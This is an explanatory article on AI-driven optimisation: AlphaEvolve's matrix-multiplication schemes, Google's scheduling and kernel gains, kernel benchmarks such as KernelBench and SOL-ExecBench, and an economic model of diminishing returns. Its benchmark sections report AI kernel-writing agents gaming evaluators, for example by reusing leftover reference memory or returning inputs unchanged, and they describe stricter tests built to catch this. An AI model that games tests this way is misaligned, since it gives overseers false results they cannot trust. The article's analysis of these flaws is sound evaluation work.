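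| 1,024 | 5 | 1.07 billion | 282 million | 255 million | 9.8% |
| 16,384 | 7 | 4.40 trillion | 678 billion | 587 billion | 13.4% |

### How AlphaEvolve reached 48

A scheme with 48 products is a list of 2,304 coefficients. They specify how much of each entry of *A* and *B* goes into each product, and how much of each product goes into each entry of the result. The scheme is correct if the coefficients satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each combination of an entry of *A*, an entry of *B*, and an entry of the result. Solving these equations is extremely hard, but a computer can check a proposed solution almost at once.

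AlphaEvolve began with a standard program that starts from random coefficients and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each new version from many random starts and recorded the smallest number of products it reached and how often it got there. According to Google DeepMind, the successful version took 15 rounds of changes. These included adding random noise and a penalty that pushed the coefficients towards whole and half numbers. Several of these ideas are also used in training neural networks. The evaluator then rounded the coefficients to make the final scheme exact.

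The researchers tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes, including rectangular ones, and set new records for 14 of them. Some examples are:

| Sizes multiplied | Ordinary method | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 40 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 27 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 84 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 120 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 125 | 93 | 93 |

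The new records save between 1.3 and 4.5 per cent of the multiplications. A good scheme for one size may still be inefficient when applied recursively to large matrices. The 3×3 scheme with 23 products, used this way, takes about *n*^2.854 multiplications for *n*×*n* matrices, more than Strassen's algorithm. Nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum for 3×3 matrices.

AlphaEvolve found the 4×4 result from a simple starting program, but for some other matrix sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting code.

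### Other schemes with 48 or fewer

Google DeepMind described its result as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. That claim holds only under several conditions, and a mathematician may have made the improvement earlier.

AlphaTensor had already reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but its scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Computers use this arithmetic in some applications, but it isn't useful for training neural networks.

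Other schemes reach 48 or fewer by swapping the order of products. In 1968, the mathematician Shmuel Winograd used the identity

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂.

The product *x*₁*x*₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, so the program can calculate it once and use it for every column. Likewise, *y*₁*y*₂ can be reused for every row. A 4×4 multiplication then takes 48 products: 32 for the entries, eight for the rows and eight for the columns. But the identity requires *x*₂*y*₂ to equal *y*₂*x*₂, which is true for numbers but generally not for matrices. The method therefore cannot be applied recursively to blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving does not compound. Mathematicians study such methods separately, as in *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025).

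The claim that AlphaEvolve was first is less secure. Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar 48-multiplication result in a paper dated November 2024. His scheme also uses complex numbers, and later work showed that no change of coordinates can remove them.

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme originally used complex numbers. A complex number has two parts, so multiplying two of them usually takes three or four ordinary multiplications, and the scheme would have saved nothing on the real numbers that AI models use. Within weeks of the announcement, Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that turned all the coefficients into ordinary fractions. Their version still takes 48 multiplications and works in any number system that allows division by two. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix.

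| Scheme for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, applied twice (1969) | 49 | None |
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | Entries must commute, so it cannot work on blocks |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| Kaporin (2024) | 48 | Needs complex numbers |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Uses complex numbers |
| Dumas and colleagues (2025) | 48 | Must be able to divide by two |

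Other groups look for new schemes without a language model. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026) describes one popular method, which starts from a correct scheme and rewrites pairs of products that share a factor, without changing their sum. Sometimes a product becomes zero and drops out. A search of this kind had already found a scheme for 5×5 matrices with 93 multiplications, the number AlphaEvolve matched.

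### Why training did not get cheaper

The 2 and 13 per cent savings are relative to Strassen's method, but AI training software normally uses the ordinary method. Compared with that, two levels of Strassen cut the number of multiplications from 64 to 49, or 23 per cent, and the new scheme cuts it by 25 per cent. If engineers have mostly passed up a 23 per cent saving for half a century, they are unlikely to switch for 25 per cent.

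One reason is the extra additions. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) count 230 additions and halvings per level in their earlier scheme, although the 2025 paper on that scheme gives 315. Even with the lower figure, seven levels on a matrix of side 16,384 take about 4.80 trillion operations in total. Strassen's method takes 4.75 trillion, and a later variant with 15 additions per level takes 4.07 trillion. The extra additions therefore cancel the entire 13 per cent saving in multiplications.

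A programmer can avoid most of the additions by stopping the recursion early and multiplying the remaining blocks in the ordinary way. One level of recursion splits the 16,384 × 16,384 matrix into 4,096 × 4,096 blocks. The additions are then a tiny share of the arithmetic, but the saving over Strassen's algorithm is back to 2 per cent.

The additions still take a disproportionate amount of time, because the chip has to fetch the numbers from memory. To add two blocks, it reads two numbers and writes one for every operation. To multiply two blocks of side 4,096, it does 4,096 operations for every number it needs to read, provided it can keep the numbers on the chip while it reuses them. AI chips do arithmetic much faster than they can move data, so they spend most of an addition waiting for data.

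Take a chip that does a quadrillion operations a second and moves three trillion bytes a second, which is close to the figures for Nvidia's H100, and suppose each number takes two bytes. Multiplying two blocks of side 4,096 takes 0.137 milliseconds, and adding them takes 0.034. For the full matrix of side 16,384, the three methods compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Block multiplications | Time multiplying (ms) | Time adding (ms) | Total (ms) |
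|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Strassen, two levels | 49 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 13.4 |
| 48-multiplication scheme, one level | 48 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 14.3 |

This is a simple estimate for a program that performs each addition separately. A program could save some of the time by doing some additions while the numbers were already on the chip. Larger matrices also favor the new scheme, because the work of multiplication grows faster with matrix size than the work of addition. On the same assumptions, the new scheme is faster than the ordinary method for matrices with sides above about 57,000, and faster than Strassen's above about 128,000. Most matrices in language models are smaller than that.

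The ordinary method suits the chips better. A matrix unit like Jalapeño's multiplies and adds in fixed circuits, so the additions take almost no extra time as long as the program follows the ordinary pattern. A fast scheme can arrange the large blocks differently, but it cannot change what happens inside the unit. It also has to add entries *before* multiplying them, and the sum of two 8-bit numbers may need nine bits, which is awkward because chips gain much of their speed from very short number formats.

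Rounding causes another problem. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and take *a*₁₁ = 1, *a*₁₂ = 0, *b*₁₂ = 2 and *b*₂₂ = 10,000. The ordinary method gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 10,000 = 2 for the top right entry. In Strassen's method, *p*₁ is 2 − 10,000 = −9,998, which the computer rounds to −10,000. It then adds *p*₂, which is 10,000, and gets 0 instead of 2.

The new scheme's error bound was at first worse than Strassen's. Dumas and colleagues calculate this bound relative to the largest entries in the two matrices. Each time the side length quadruples, the bound grows by a factor of 144 for Strassen's method and 288 for their first 48-multiplication scheme. Their 2026 version reduces the 288 to 148. In tests on random matrices, it was almost always more accurate than the other fast methods, including Strassen's. However, it needs 284 additions, doublings and halvings per level,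 so the better accuracy requires more of the operations that slow the method down.

### The 2026 bound on the exponent

Mathematicians also ask how fast matrix multiplication could be for extremely large matrices. They write the number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices as roughly *n*^ω and look for the smallest possible exponent, ω. It cannot be less than 2, because the result has *n*² entries. The 48-multiplication scheme gives an upper bound of 2.792, but mathematicians had already reached about 2.780 by 1979 and had since lowered the bound to 2.371339.

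In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, by Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues at Google DeepMind and three American universities, lowered the upper bound on ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, to 2.371177. Earlier work had turned the question into an optimisation problem in which any valid setting of the variables proves a bound on ω. The team rewrote this problem to run on AI chips, which let them increase the number of variables from about 25,000 to nearly seven million. AlphaEvolve then improved the program that adjusted the variables, and each candidate took about five hours on one graphics processor. The team checked the answer in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

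The exponent fell by 0.000162. About 60 per cent of this drop came from the researchers' own program and about 40 per cent from AlphaEvolve's changes to it. Dupont and colleagues consider the improvement comparable to most others in the past 40 years, which is fair, although the previous two were larger, at 0.000314 and 0.000213. They expect that similar work could bring further modest gains, but that a large improvement will probably need new mathematical ideas.

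The new bound has almost no practical value. Going by the exponent alone, it would save 0.16 per cent of the operations for a matrix of side 16,384. Saving 1 per cent would require a side of about 10²⁷, and no computer could store such a matrix. The exponent also leaves out the constant factor in the operation count, which is so large for algorithms of this kind that nobody uses them on real matrices.

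### A theorem and a cheaper training run

Both results are theorems. Anyone can check the 48-multiplication scheme with algebra, and it will remain true however chips change. A saving in training, by contrast, depends on a particular model, program and chip, so someone has to measure it, and it may disappear when the company buys new chips.

AlphaEvolve can search for algorithms that use fewer multiplications or ones that run faster, depending on the evaluator. For the 4×4 problem, the evaluator scored schemes by their number of multiplications and ignored additions, memory traffic and rounding error, so the search did not favour schemes that would run quickly. To speed up Gemini's training, Google used AlphaEvolve to find better ways of dividing large multiplications into pieces for its chips. Google DeepMind says this work, which did not rely on the 48-multiplication scheme, cut training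 time by 1 per cent.

The scheme could still become useful if engineers find a way to overlap the additions with other work, or if future chips can move data much faster relative to their arithmetic. To show that it helps, engineers would have to time it against the best ordinary kernel on the same chip, with the matrix sizes and number formats that language models use, then train a model with it and check that the extra rounding error does no harm.

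## Gains in kernels, compilers and data-centre scheduling

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve, besides cutting Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, improved scheduling in Google's data centres and sped up attention kernels. These gains are modest, and all the figures are Google's own. Other groups report that AI-written kernels run several times as fast as standard code, but some of those speedups came from slow comparison code or faulty tests.

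### Recovering stranded compute

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each new job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processors are still free, no further job will fit. Engineers call the leftover resources stranded. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that gives each suitable machine a score. Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other goals.

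Google DeepMind published the rule in full. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. Then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The last two terms add up to 2 if *c* and *m* are equal, and to more if they differ. The rule therefore favours machines on which the job would take similar shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so both shares are 0.25 and the score is −2.5. Machine B has 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so the shares are 0.5 and 0.125 and the score is −4.875. The job goes to A, leaving 6 processors and 24 gigabytes free, the same proportions as before. On B it would have left 2 processors and 56 gigabytes, and much of that memory might have stayed idle.

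The search started from the rule Google already used. A simulator tested each candidate on past records of jobs and machines, and the researchers then tried the winner on more recent records that the search had not used. The winner beat the old rule, so Google installed it on all its machines. Measurements after the change agreed with the simulator. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing resources in Google's fleet. By May 2025, it had been in use for more than a year.

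The rule ranks only machines that Borg has already found suitable for a job, so a bad score cannot send the job to a machine that can't run it. The researchers also considered a system trained by reinforcement learning, but chose the rule because it performed better and because engineers can read it, predict its behaviour and fix it if something goes wrong.

This is the best-supported of AlphaEvolve's results inside Google. The researchers compared the new rule with one already in use, tested it on fresh data and measured it again after installation. But they do not explain how they separated the rule's effect from changes in the jobs themselves, or how uncertain the 0.7 per cent figure is. It is also unclear how much the rule helps AI, because the formula has terms for ordinary processors and memory but none for AI chips, and Google's fleet also runs products such as its search engine.

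### A better way to divide a multiplication

The Gemini result concerns a matrix multiplication kernel. The matrices are too large to fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and multiplies the tiles one after another. Large tiles let the chip reuse each number many times before fetching the next, but the tiles have to fit in fast memory and suit the shape of the matrix. For example, a matrix 1,100 columns wide needs three tiles of 512 columns. These span 1,536 columns, so 28 per cent of the width is padding. Three tiles of 384 columns would leave less than 5 per cent.

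Engineers usually choose tile sizes with a handwritten rule or with automatic tuning. Writing a rule requires detailed knowledge of the kernel and the chip. In automatic tuning, a program times many settings on the chip and keeps the fastest. Tuning is reliable, but it has to be rerun whenever the shape of the matrices changes, and researchers have to wait for it to finish.

AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that would choose good tiles for any shape. The researchers collected the shapes that people at Google were using. The search timed each candidate rule on real TPUs with half of these shapes, and the researchers kept the other half for a final test. The new rule could not introduce a mathematical mistake, because it changed only how the kernel divided the work.

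The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had written. Google installed the new rule and reports that Gemini's overall training time fell by 1 per cent. It also reports that the search took days instead of several months of engineering work. Google DeepMind's announcement, published at the same time, puts the engineering work at weeks rather than months, and neither account gives the basis for its estimate.

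### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

Amdahl's law, which Nathan Lambert applied to research agents, explains why the saving shrank from 23 per cent to 1. If one part of a program takes up a share *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The expression under the fraction bar is the new running time, as a share of the old. For Gemini it is 0.99, so the kernel's share of training time must have been

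*p* = 0.01 / (1 − 1/*s*).

The phrase "23% kernel speedup" has two possible meanings. If the kernel ran at 1.23 times its old speed, it had been taking about 5.3 per cent of the training time. If it took 23 per cent less time, it ran at 1.30 times its old speed and had been taking about 4.3 per cent. The table shows how much training time different improvements to this kernel would save in each case.

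| Change to the kernel | Time saved if 23% means 1.23 times the speed | Time saved if 23% means 23% less time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's improvement | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Twice the original speed | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Ten times the original speed | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| No time at all | 5.3% | 4.3% |

Even if the kernel took no time, Gemini's training would run only about 1.05 or 1.06 times as fast as it did originally. AlphaEvolve has already achieved part of that speedup, so all further work on this kernel, by people or machines, could cut the present training time by at most 3.4 to 4.4 per cent.

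These shares are approximate. Any saving from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent rounds to 1, and on the first reading that range would put the kernel's share between 2.7 and 8 per cent. The 23 per cent is also an average, and a training run may use some shapes much more than others.

A tool can do more by improving many kernels than by improving one. If kernels that take up half the training time all ran 1.23 times as fast, training would take 9.3 per cent less time. Automation may therefore help most with kernels that were never worth months of an engineer's time.

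The loss is much smaller if one step takes up most of the program's running time. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, researchers at Google and Georgia Tech tried to speed up software that calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. One step took 9.4 of the 10 milliseconds needed for a basic operation. AlphaEvolve cut that step to 3.5 milliseconds, which made the whole operation 2.5 times as fast, at about 4 milliseconds. Nearly half of the saving came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats.

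The search ran for up to 24 hours on 100 TPUs, starting from the best code that experts had written. Two operations in another encryption system became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. All of these improvements are over expert code, but the amount of tuning behind that code varies widely. Specialists had probably spent less time tuning this encryption software for TPUs than Google's engineers had spent on Gemini.

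The encryption team scored candidates by the running time of the whole function, so a change that sped up one kernel but slowed down the code around it would gain nothing. A programmer still has to review the best version before adding it to the library, because nobody yet has a reliable automatic way to prove that the old and new programs always give the same result.

### Machine learning inside the compiler

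Compilers make thousands of small decisions as they translate a program, mostly by following rules of thumb. One decision is whether to copy a short function into each place that uses it. Copying saves the time spent jumping to the function and back, and may let the compiler simplify the code. It can also make the program larger, and the effect of one copy depends on what the compiler does next.

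Google's MLGO project, introduced in 2021, replaces some of a compiler's optimisation rules with small neural networks. To train one, the system compiles many programs, measures the results and adjusts the network to favour decisions that led to smaller or faster code. Engineers then build the network into the compiler. The network chooses only between options that leave the program's meaning unchanged, so a poor choice makes the program larger or slower but not wrong. Such tools are narrower than AlphaEvolve, which can rewrite the rules themselves.

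Google's XLA compiler translates a model through several intermediate versions, each closer to the instructions the chip will run. AlphaEvolve has also directly edited this intermediate code, for the attention step of a model that Google runs on GPUs at large scale. Engineers don't normally edit such code, because it is hard to read and the compiler has already optimised it heavily.

AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32 per cent faster and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs 15 per cent faster. Every edit had to match the original's results on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed the final version was correct for all inputs. The announcement gives the attention figure as "up to" 32.5 per cent. Both accounts cover a single configuration of one model. Neither gives the kernel's share of the model's running time or a measurement from production, so the saving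 for a user of the model could be large or hardly noticeable.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind added that AlphaEvolve had provided "insights" for new compiler strategies that cut the storage needed for software by nearly 9 per cent. It did not say which compiler or programs were involved, what the earlier strategy was, or how much of the work people did. A smaller program needs less disk space and memory. It may also run a little faster if more of it fits in the processor's fast memory, but the storage saving does not translate into an equal gain in compute for AI.

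In the same announcement, Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest networks of the kind used for language models. That halves the training time, compared with a 1 per cent reduction for Gemini, but the two starting points were probably very different. Google's specialists had already tuned the Gemini code for years. Google DeepMind doesn't describe Klarna's original code, and a company with fewer such specialists may have had many easy improvements left to find.

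### The AI CUDA Engineer

Outsiders cannot time Gemini's kernels, but they can test AI-written kernels on public problems. The best-known set is KernelBench, which has 250 problems. In each, the AI receives a piece of a neural network written in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, and must write a faster version that produces the same output. The easiest problems contain one operation, those at the next level combine several, and the hardest are complete networks.

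*KernelBench* (2025) mainly compares kernels written by language models with PyTorch's "eager" mode, which runs operations one at a time using ready-made kernels. In early 2025, models given a single attempt produced a faster kernel on fewer than 20 per cent of the problems on average. Eager mode is a fairly weak baseline because it writes every intermediate result to memory and then reads it back, so a programmer can often beat it by fusing several operations into one kernel.

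In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Some of the kernels appeared to run about 100 times as fast as PyTorch. A user of the social network X soon found that a 100-fold gain came from a flaw in the evaluator. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper on a later kernel-writing system, attributes the false gain to reused reference memory.

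The evaluator ran the trusted PyTorch version to get the right answer, which stayed in the GPU's memory afterwards. A new kernel could then receive the same memory for its own output. If the kernel did little or no work, the right answer was still there, so the evaluator found no difference between the two outputs and recorded the kernel as correct and extremely fast. This could happen without anyone programming the agent to cheat, because a search that keeps the fastest "correct" kernel will keep this one if it ever comes up.

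That September, Sakana AI's researchers examined such loopholes more widely in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their system on the 200 easier KernelBench problems, and its kernels were 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch on average. After they removed the problems with loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

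Many of these loopholes were in the problems themselves. In some, the correct output hardly changed when the input did, so a kernel could return nearly the same numbers every time. In others, the PyTorch code did unnecessary work that a kernel could skip and still be correct. Skipping that work does speed up that program, but it doesn't help an engineer whose code has no such waste. METR had already identified about 40 problematic tasks in the benchmark.

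Lange and colleagues built a replacement that tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states for the network, and times it in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust the network. On these problems, their best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as eager mode in the forward pass, but gains in the backward pass were smaller. Training needs both passes, so a large gain in the forward pass alone overstates the benefit for training.

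Language models also checked kernels for errors before they were run on a GPU. In tests on small sets of kernels, these checks were right 73 to 82 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to avoid some wasted runs, but each kernel still has to pass the tests on the chip.

### Stricter tests

Other researchers have since tightened the tests. *The FM Agent* (2025) cuts the error limit to a hundredth of the original and times each kernel 128 times instead of 10. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with those in Sakana AI's public archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, it uses the archive's fastest supposedly correct kernel after rejecting any that cheated or merely called PyTorch.

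*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter. The team, from Meta and Stanford, included Azalia Mirhoseini, a leader of the AlphaChip project. They gave seven recent language models the KernelBench problems, took the best of five attempts at each, and changed the scoring in two ways.

The first change turned on a PyTorch setting that the original benchmark had left off. The setting takes one line of code and lets PyTorch use the special circuits for matrix multiplication in Nvidia's recent GPUs, with a slight loss of precision. A language model could therefore beat PyTorch on the original benchmark by turning on a feature that most engineers already use. The setting made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24 per cent of the problems.

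The other change was a set of hidden tests. The original inputs were all random numbers between 0 and 1, so Zhang and colleagues also tried numbers three times as large, a hundredth as large, and negative. The negative numbers were needed to catch one of GPT-5.5's kernels. It was meant to calculate ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. With only positive inputs, the kernel could return them unchanged, and the original test credited it with a 374-fold speed-up.

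GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models. Under the old scoring, its correct kernels were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch, but with both changes they were only 0.88 times as fast. These figures are geometric means, so a kernel at twice PyTorch's speed and another at half its speed cancel out. Most of the drop came from the faster PyTorch setting. On problems that combine several operations, that setting alone cut the figure from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85.

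A tool that scores below 1 can still be useful, because an engineer would use its kernels only where they were faster than PyTorch's. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half the problems even under the new rules. But 28 per cent of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch's, which can be a problem if a model already fills the chip's memory.

The models also could not run their code, see the result and try again, which AlphaEvolve and similar tools do hundreds or thousands of times. The 0.88 therefore measures how well these models wrote kernels unaided in May 2026, and is weak evidence of what a long search can achieve.

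### Longer searches

Several groups have combined language models with such a search. Meta's KernelEvolve writes kernels for several kinds of chip, including the company's own. TTT-Discover keeps training a language model while the model works on a single problem, such as writing a kernel for TriMul, an operation used to predict protein shapes. The model can become very good at that problem without getting better at others, which suits a kernel that will run billions of times.

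In *Kernel-Smith*, Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected records of earlier searches and trained a model on the individual edits that had brought the largest gains. In the same search loop, their model reached a higher average speed-up on KernelBench than Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Because they measured speed-ups against eager mode, the results show which model searches best but not whether its kernels beat expert code.

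Du and colleagues made their timings repeatable to within 1 per cent, because a lucky measurement can send a search in the wrong direction. They also made sure that each kernel really ran and did not fall back to PyTorch. Some strong models made changes that passed every test but had no practical value, such as rewriting a simple addition in another language, and these were harder to detect automatically.

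The maintainers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two programs for running language models, accepted some of the code produced with Kernel-Smith. This is evidence that the tool can help with real software, but it doesn't show how much faster either program became.

The largest gains over a carefully chosen baseline come from CompoundingKernel. Qu and colleagues ran more than a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 at once. For each problem, one agent looked through the kernels found so far and decided what to try next, and other agents wrote and timed the new versions. People decided which kernels to submit and approved changes to the system, but did not write the kernels.

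They used SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark from Nvidia with 235 problems drawn from 124 real models. Nvidia compares each kernel with an optimised PyTorch version and with an estimate of the shortest time the chip could possibly take. The score for one size of input is

score = (*b* − *l*) / ((*k* − *l*) + (*b* − *l*)),

where *b* is the time of Nvidia's PyTorch version, *k* the time of the new kernel, and *l* the limit. If Nvidia's version takes 100 microseconds, the new kernel 25 and the limit is 10, the score is 90 / (15 + 90) = 0.86. A kernel that only matched Nvidia's version would score 0.5, and one that reached the limit would score 1.

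By 11 November 2026, CompoundingKernel led the three public rankings that Amazon had entered. Over their 209 problems, its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's PyTorch version. They were 4.04 times as fast on single operations, 3.62 on combined operations, and 9.19 on problems that use very short number formats. One kernel was 1,062 times as fast, but without it the overall average would still be about 4.3.

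Amazon also compared the kernels with torch.compile, PyTorch's own tool for combining and speeding up operations, and got a figure of 11.2. The kernels had not suddenly improved. The comparison code was 2.11 times slower than Nvidia's version, and Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed, which added a factor of 1.19. Multiplying these by the kernels' speed-up at the time gives

4.47 × 2.11 × 1.19 ≈ 11.2.

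Nvidia's version is a stronger baseline than either of PyTorch's standard modes, but it isn't the best that an expert could write by hand for each problem. The tests ran on Nvidia's B200, a recent chip with features that the standard libraries do not yet use for many of these operations, so CompoundingKernel was often writing the first kernel to take full advantage of the hardware. It did much less well on some problems, and 21 of its 209 kernels were less than 1.5 times as fast as Nvidia's version, including two that were slower.

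Good kernels for a new chip are valuable, but the difference between the 4.40 and the 0.88 for GPT-5.5 does not measure how fast AI has improved, because CompoundingKernel used a newer model and a long search, and was tested on different problems and a chip with more unused potential.

Its search also found ways to score without doing the required work, but Qu and colleagues say they caught these before submitting anything. Their checks cover unusual input sizes, extreme values and misuse of memory. In one case they discarded a kernel that ran 1.62 times as fast as the baseline because it failed on extreme inputs, and they temporarily had to accept a correct one that ran at 0.48 times the baseline speed. They also found that their own scorer had sometimes passed kernels after running only part of the test. Typical kernels in this project are about 7,000 lines long, so people cannot read them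 all and have to rely on the tests.

### Who measured the gains

The results differ in both the quality of the comparison code and the independence of the people who did the timing.

| Result | Compared with | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of compute recovered | Google's previous scheduling rule | Google |
| Gemini kernel 23% faster | Expert-written tiling rule | Google |
| Attention kernel 32% faster | Code optimised by Google's compiler | Google |
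| Encryption 1.18 to 2.5 times as fast | Expert-written libraries | The researchers who ran the search |
| Sakana AI's kernels, 1.49 times as fast | PyTorch eager mode | Sakana AI |
| GPT-5.5's kernels, 0.88 times as fast | PyTorch with faster matrix multiplication | Researchers at Meta and Stanford |
| CompoundingKernel, 4.40 times as fast | Nvidia's optimised PyTorch | Nvidia's benchmark site |

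Only the last two had their speed measured by someone other than the tool's developer. Nvidia's site runs every submitted kernel on its own hardware, so Amazon could not have gained from a favourable clock speed or a faulty timer on Amazon's machines. The site also has to detect cheating. In Nvidia's earlier trials of the benchmark, the checks rejected 589 kernels, 14.5 per cent of those that Nvidia's own agents submitted.

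An auditor could check the Gemini figure by running the same stretch of training on the same TPUs, several times with the old tiling rule and several times with the new one. Several runs are necessary because ordinary variation could hide or imitate a 1 per cent change. The auditor would also need to see how much time each kernel takes, which would replace the estimate of 4 to 5 per cent with a measurement. None of this would require Google to publish its code. Google could test the scheduling rule by returning a random selection of its machines to the old rule for a few weeks and comparing how much compute was stranded in each group.

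Tests of public kernels should compare them with the fastest expert-written kernel available, on the same chip and in the same number format. Someone other than the developer should choose the inputs, do the timing, and then measure how much the throughput of a complete model increases when it uses the tested kernel. Qu and colleagues plan to run this full-model test themselves with CompoundingKernel, and expect a much smaller gain than the benchmark suggests because the software that runs language models already uses well-tuned kernels.

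## Whether the gains continue or run out

A search that makes a kernel four times as fast leaves less for the next search to find. But gains across AI development as a whole might still continue, because better AI models may find more and engineers can turn to other programs. In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty built a small mathematical model from their comparison of AI agents to robots that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. In the model, a tool can beat people at first without changing the long-run pace of progress.

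### The apple-picking model

Each apple stands for a possible improvement to a program. People can find any of them, but an agent can find only a share λ, the ones within its reach. Let *r*ₕ be the rate at which people find unpicked apples per unit of money, and *r*ₐ the agent's rate. If the owner spends *x*ₕ on people and *x*ₐ on the agent, then

share remaining = λ*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ).

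The part that begins with λ covers improvements that both people and the agent can find, and the rest covers those that only people can find. The share remaining never falls below 1 − λ, however much the owner spends on the agent alone.

The agent is worth starting if λ*r*ₐ is greater than *r*ₕ, because its first dollar then finds more than a person's would. The owner should switch back to people once another dollar would find just as much either way, which happens at

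*x*ₐ = (1/*r*ₐ) × ln[λ(*r*ₐ − *r*ₕ) / ((1 − λ)*r*ₕ)].

Suppose that 40 of every 100 improvements are within the agent's reach, that people work at rate 1 and that the agent works at rate 5. The rule gives (1/5) × ln(0.4 × 4 / 0.6), or about 0.2 units of money spent on the agent. By then the agent has found 25 of its 40 improvements, and it is finding the other 15 at a rate of 5 × 15 = 75 per unit of money. People can look for all 75 improvements that remain, so at rate 1 they would also find 75 per unit. With another 0.2 units, the agent would find 9 more improvements, while people would find 13.

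The next table compares this plan with one that never uses the agent.

| Total spent | Improvements left, people only | Improvements left, agent first and then people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 82.2 | 75.0 |
| 0.5 | 60.7 | 55.3 |
| 1 | 36.8 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

From the switch onwards, the plan with the agent has about 9 per cent fewer improvements left to find. That percentage stays constant because each further unit of human work removes the same fraction of what remains under both plans. Progress jumps once and then returns to its old rate. People would have needed 0.29 units to find the agent's 25 improvements, so the agent gives its owner a one-time saving of about 0.09 units.

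How much an agent can improve a program also depends on who has already worked on it. An agent can improve a program that only people have worked on, but it can add little after a similar agent has worked on it.

Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out several things that could matter. People in the model search at random, though real engineers can steer towards ideas an agent is unlikely to have tried. The model also assumes that the agent never helps people with their own work and that nobody has to wait for compute to run experiments.

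### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy used a coding agent to improve the training program of nanochat, his open project for building small language models. The agent changed the code, trained a model for about five minutes on one GPU, and kept the change if the model got better at predicting text. He called the system autoresearch. In about two days it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Fortune (2026) reports that the same 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11 per cent faster. The newsletter article *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

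Karpathy had missed these improvements when he tuned the program himself, and they carried over to a larger model, so most were probably real. Most were also small adjustments, such as new constants for the optimiser, the rule that updates a network's weights during training. Some only changed the random seed, which can improve a score only by luck. On the nanochat leaderboard, just two changes in the week to 5 February had cut training time by 9 per cent, from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. One combined a larger model with lower-precision arithmetic, and the other processed more text at each step.

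A later round of autoresearch found nearly as much as before, but its new material came from people, so it doesn't contradict the apple-picking model. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that this round cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, another 8 per cent. He had changed the agent's instructions, telling it to look for inspiration in a public contest where people had been speeding up a similar program for almost two years. It came back with changes to the network's architecture as well as more tuning.

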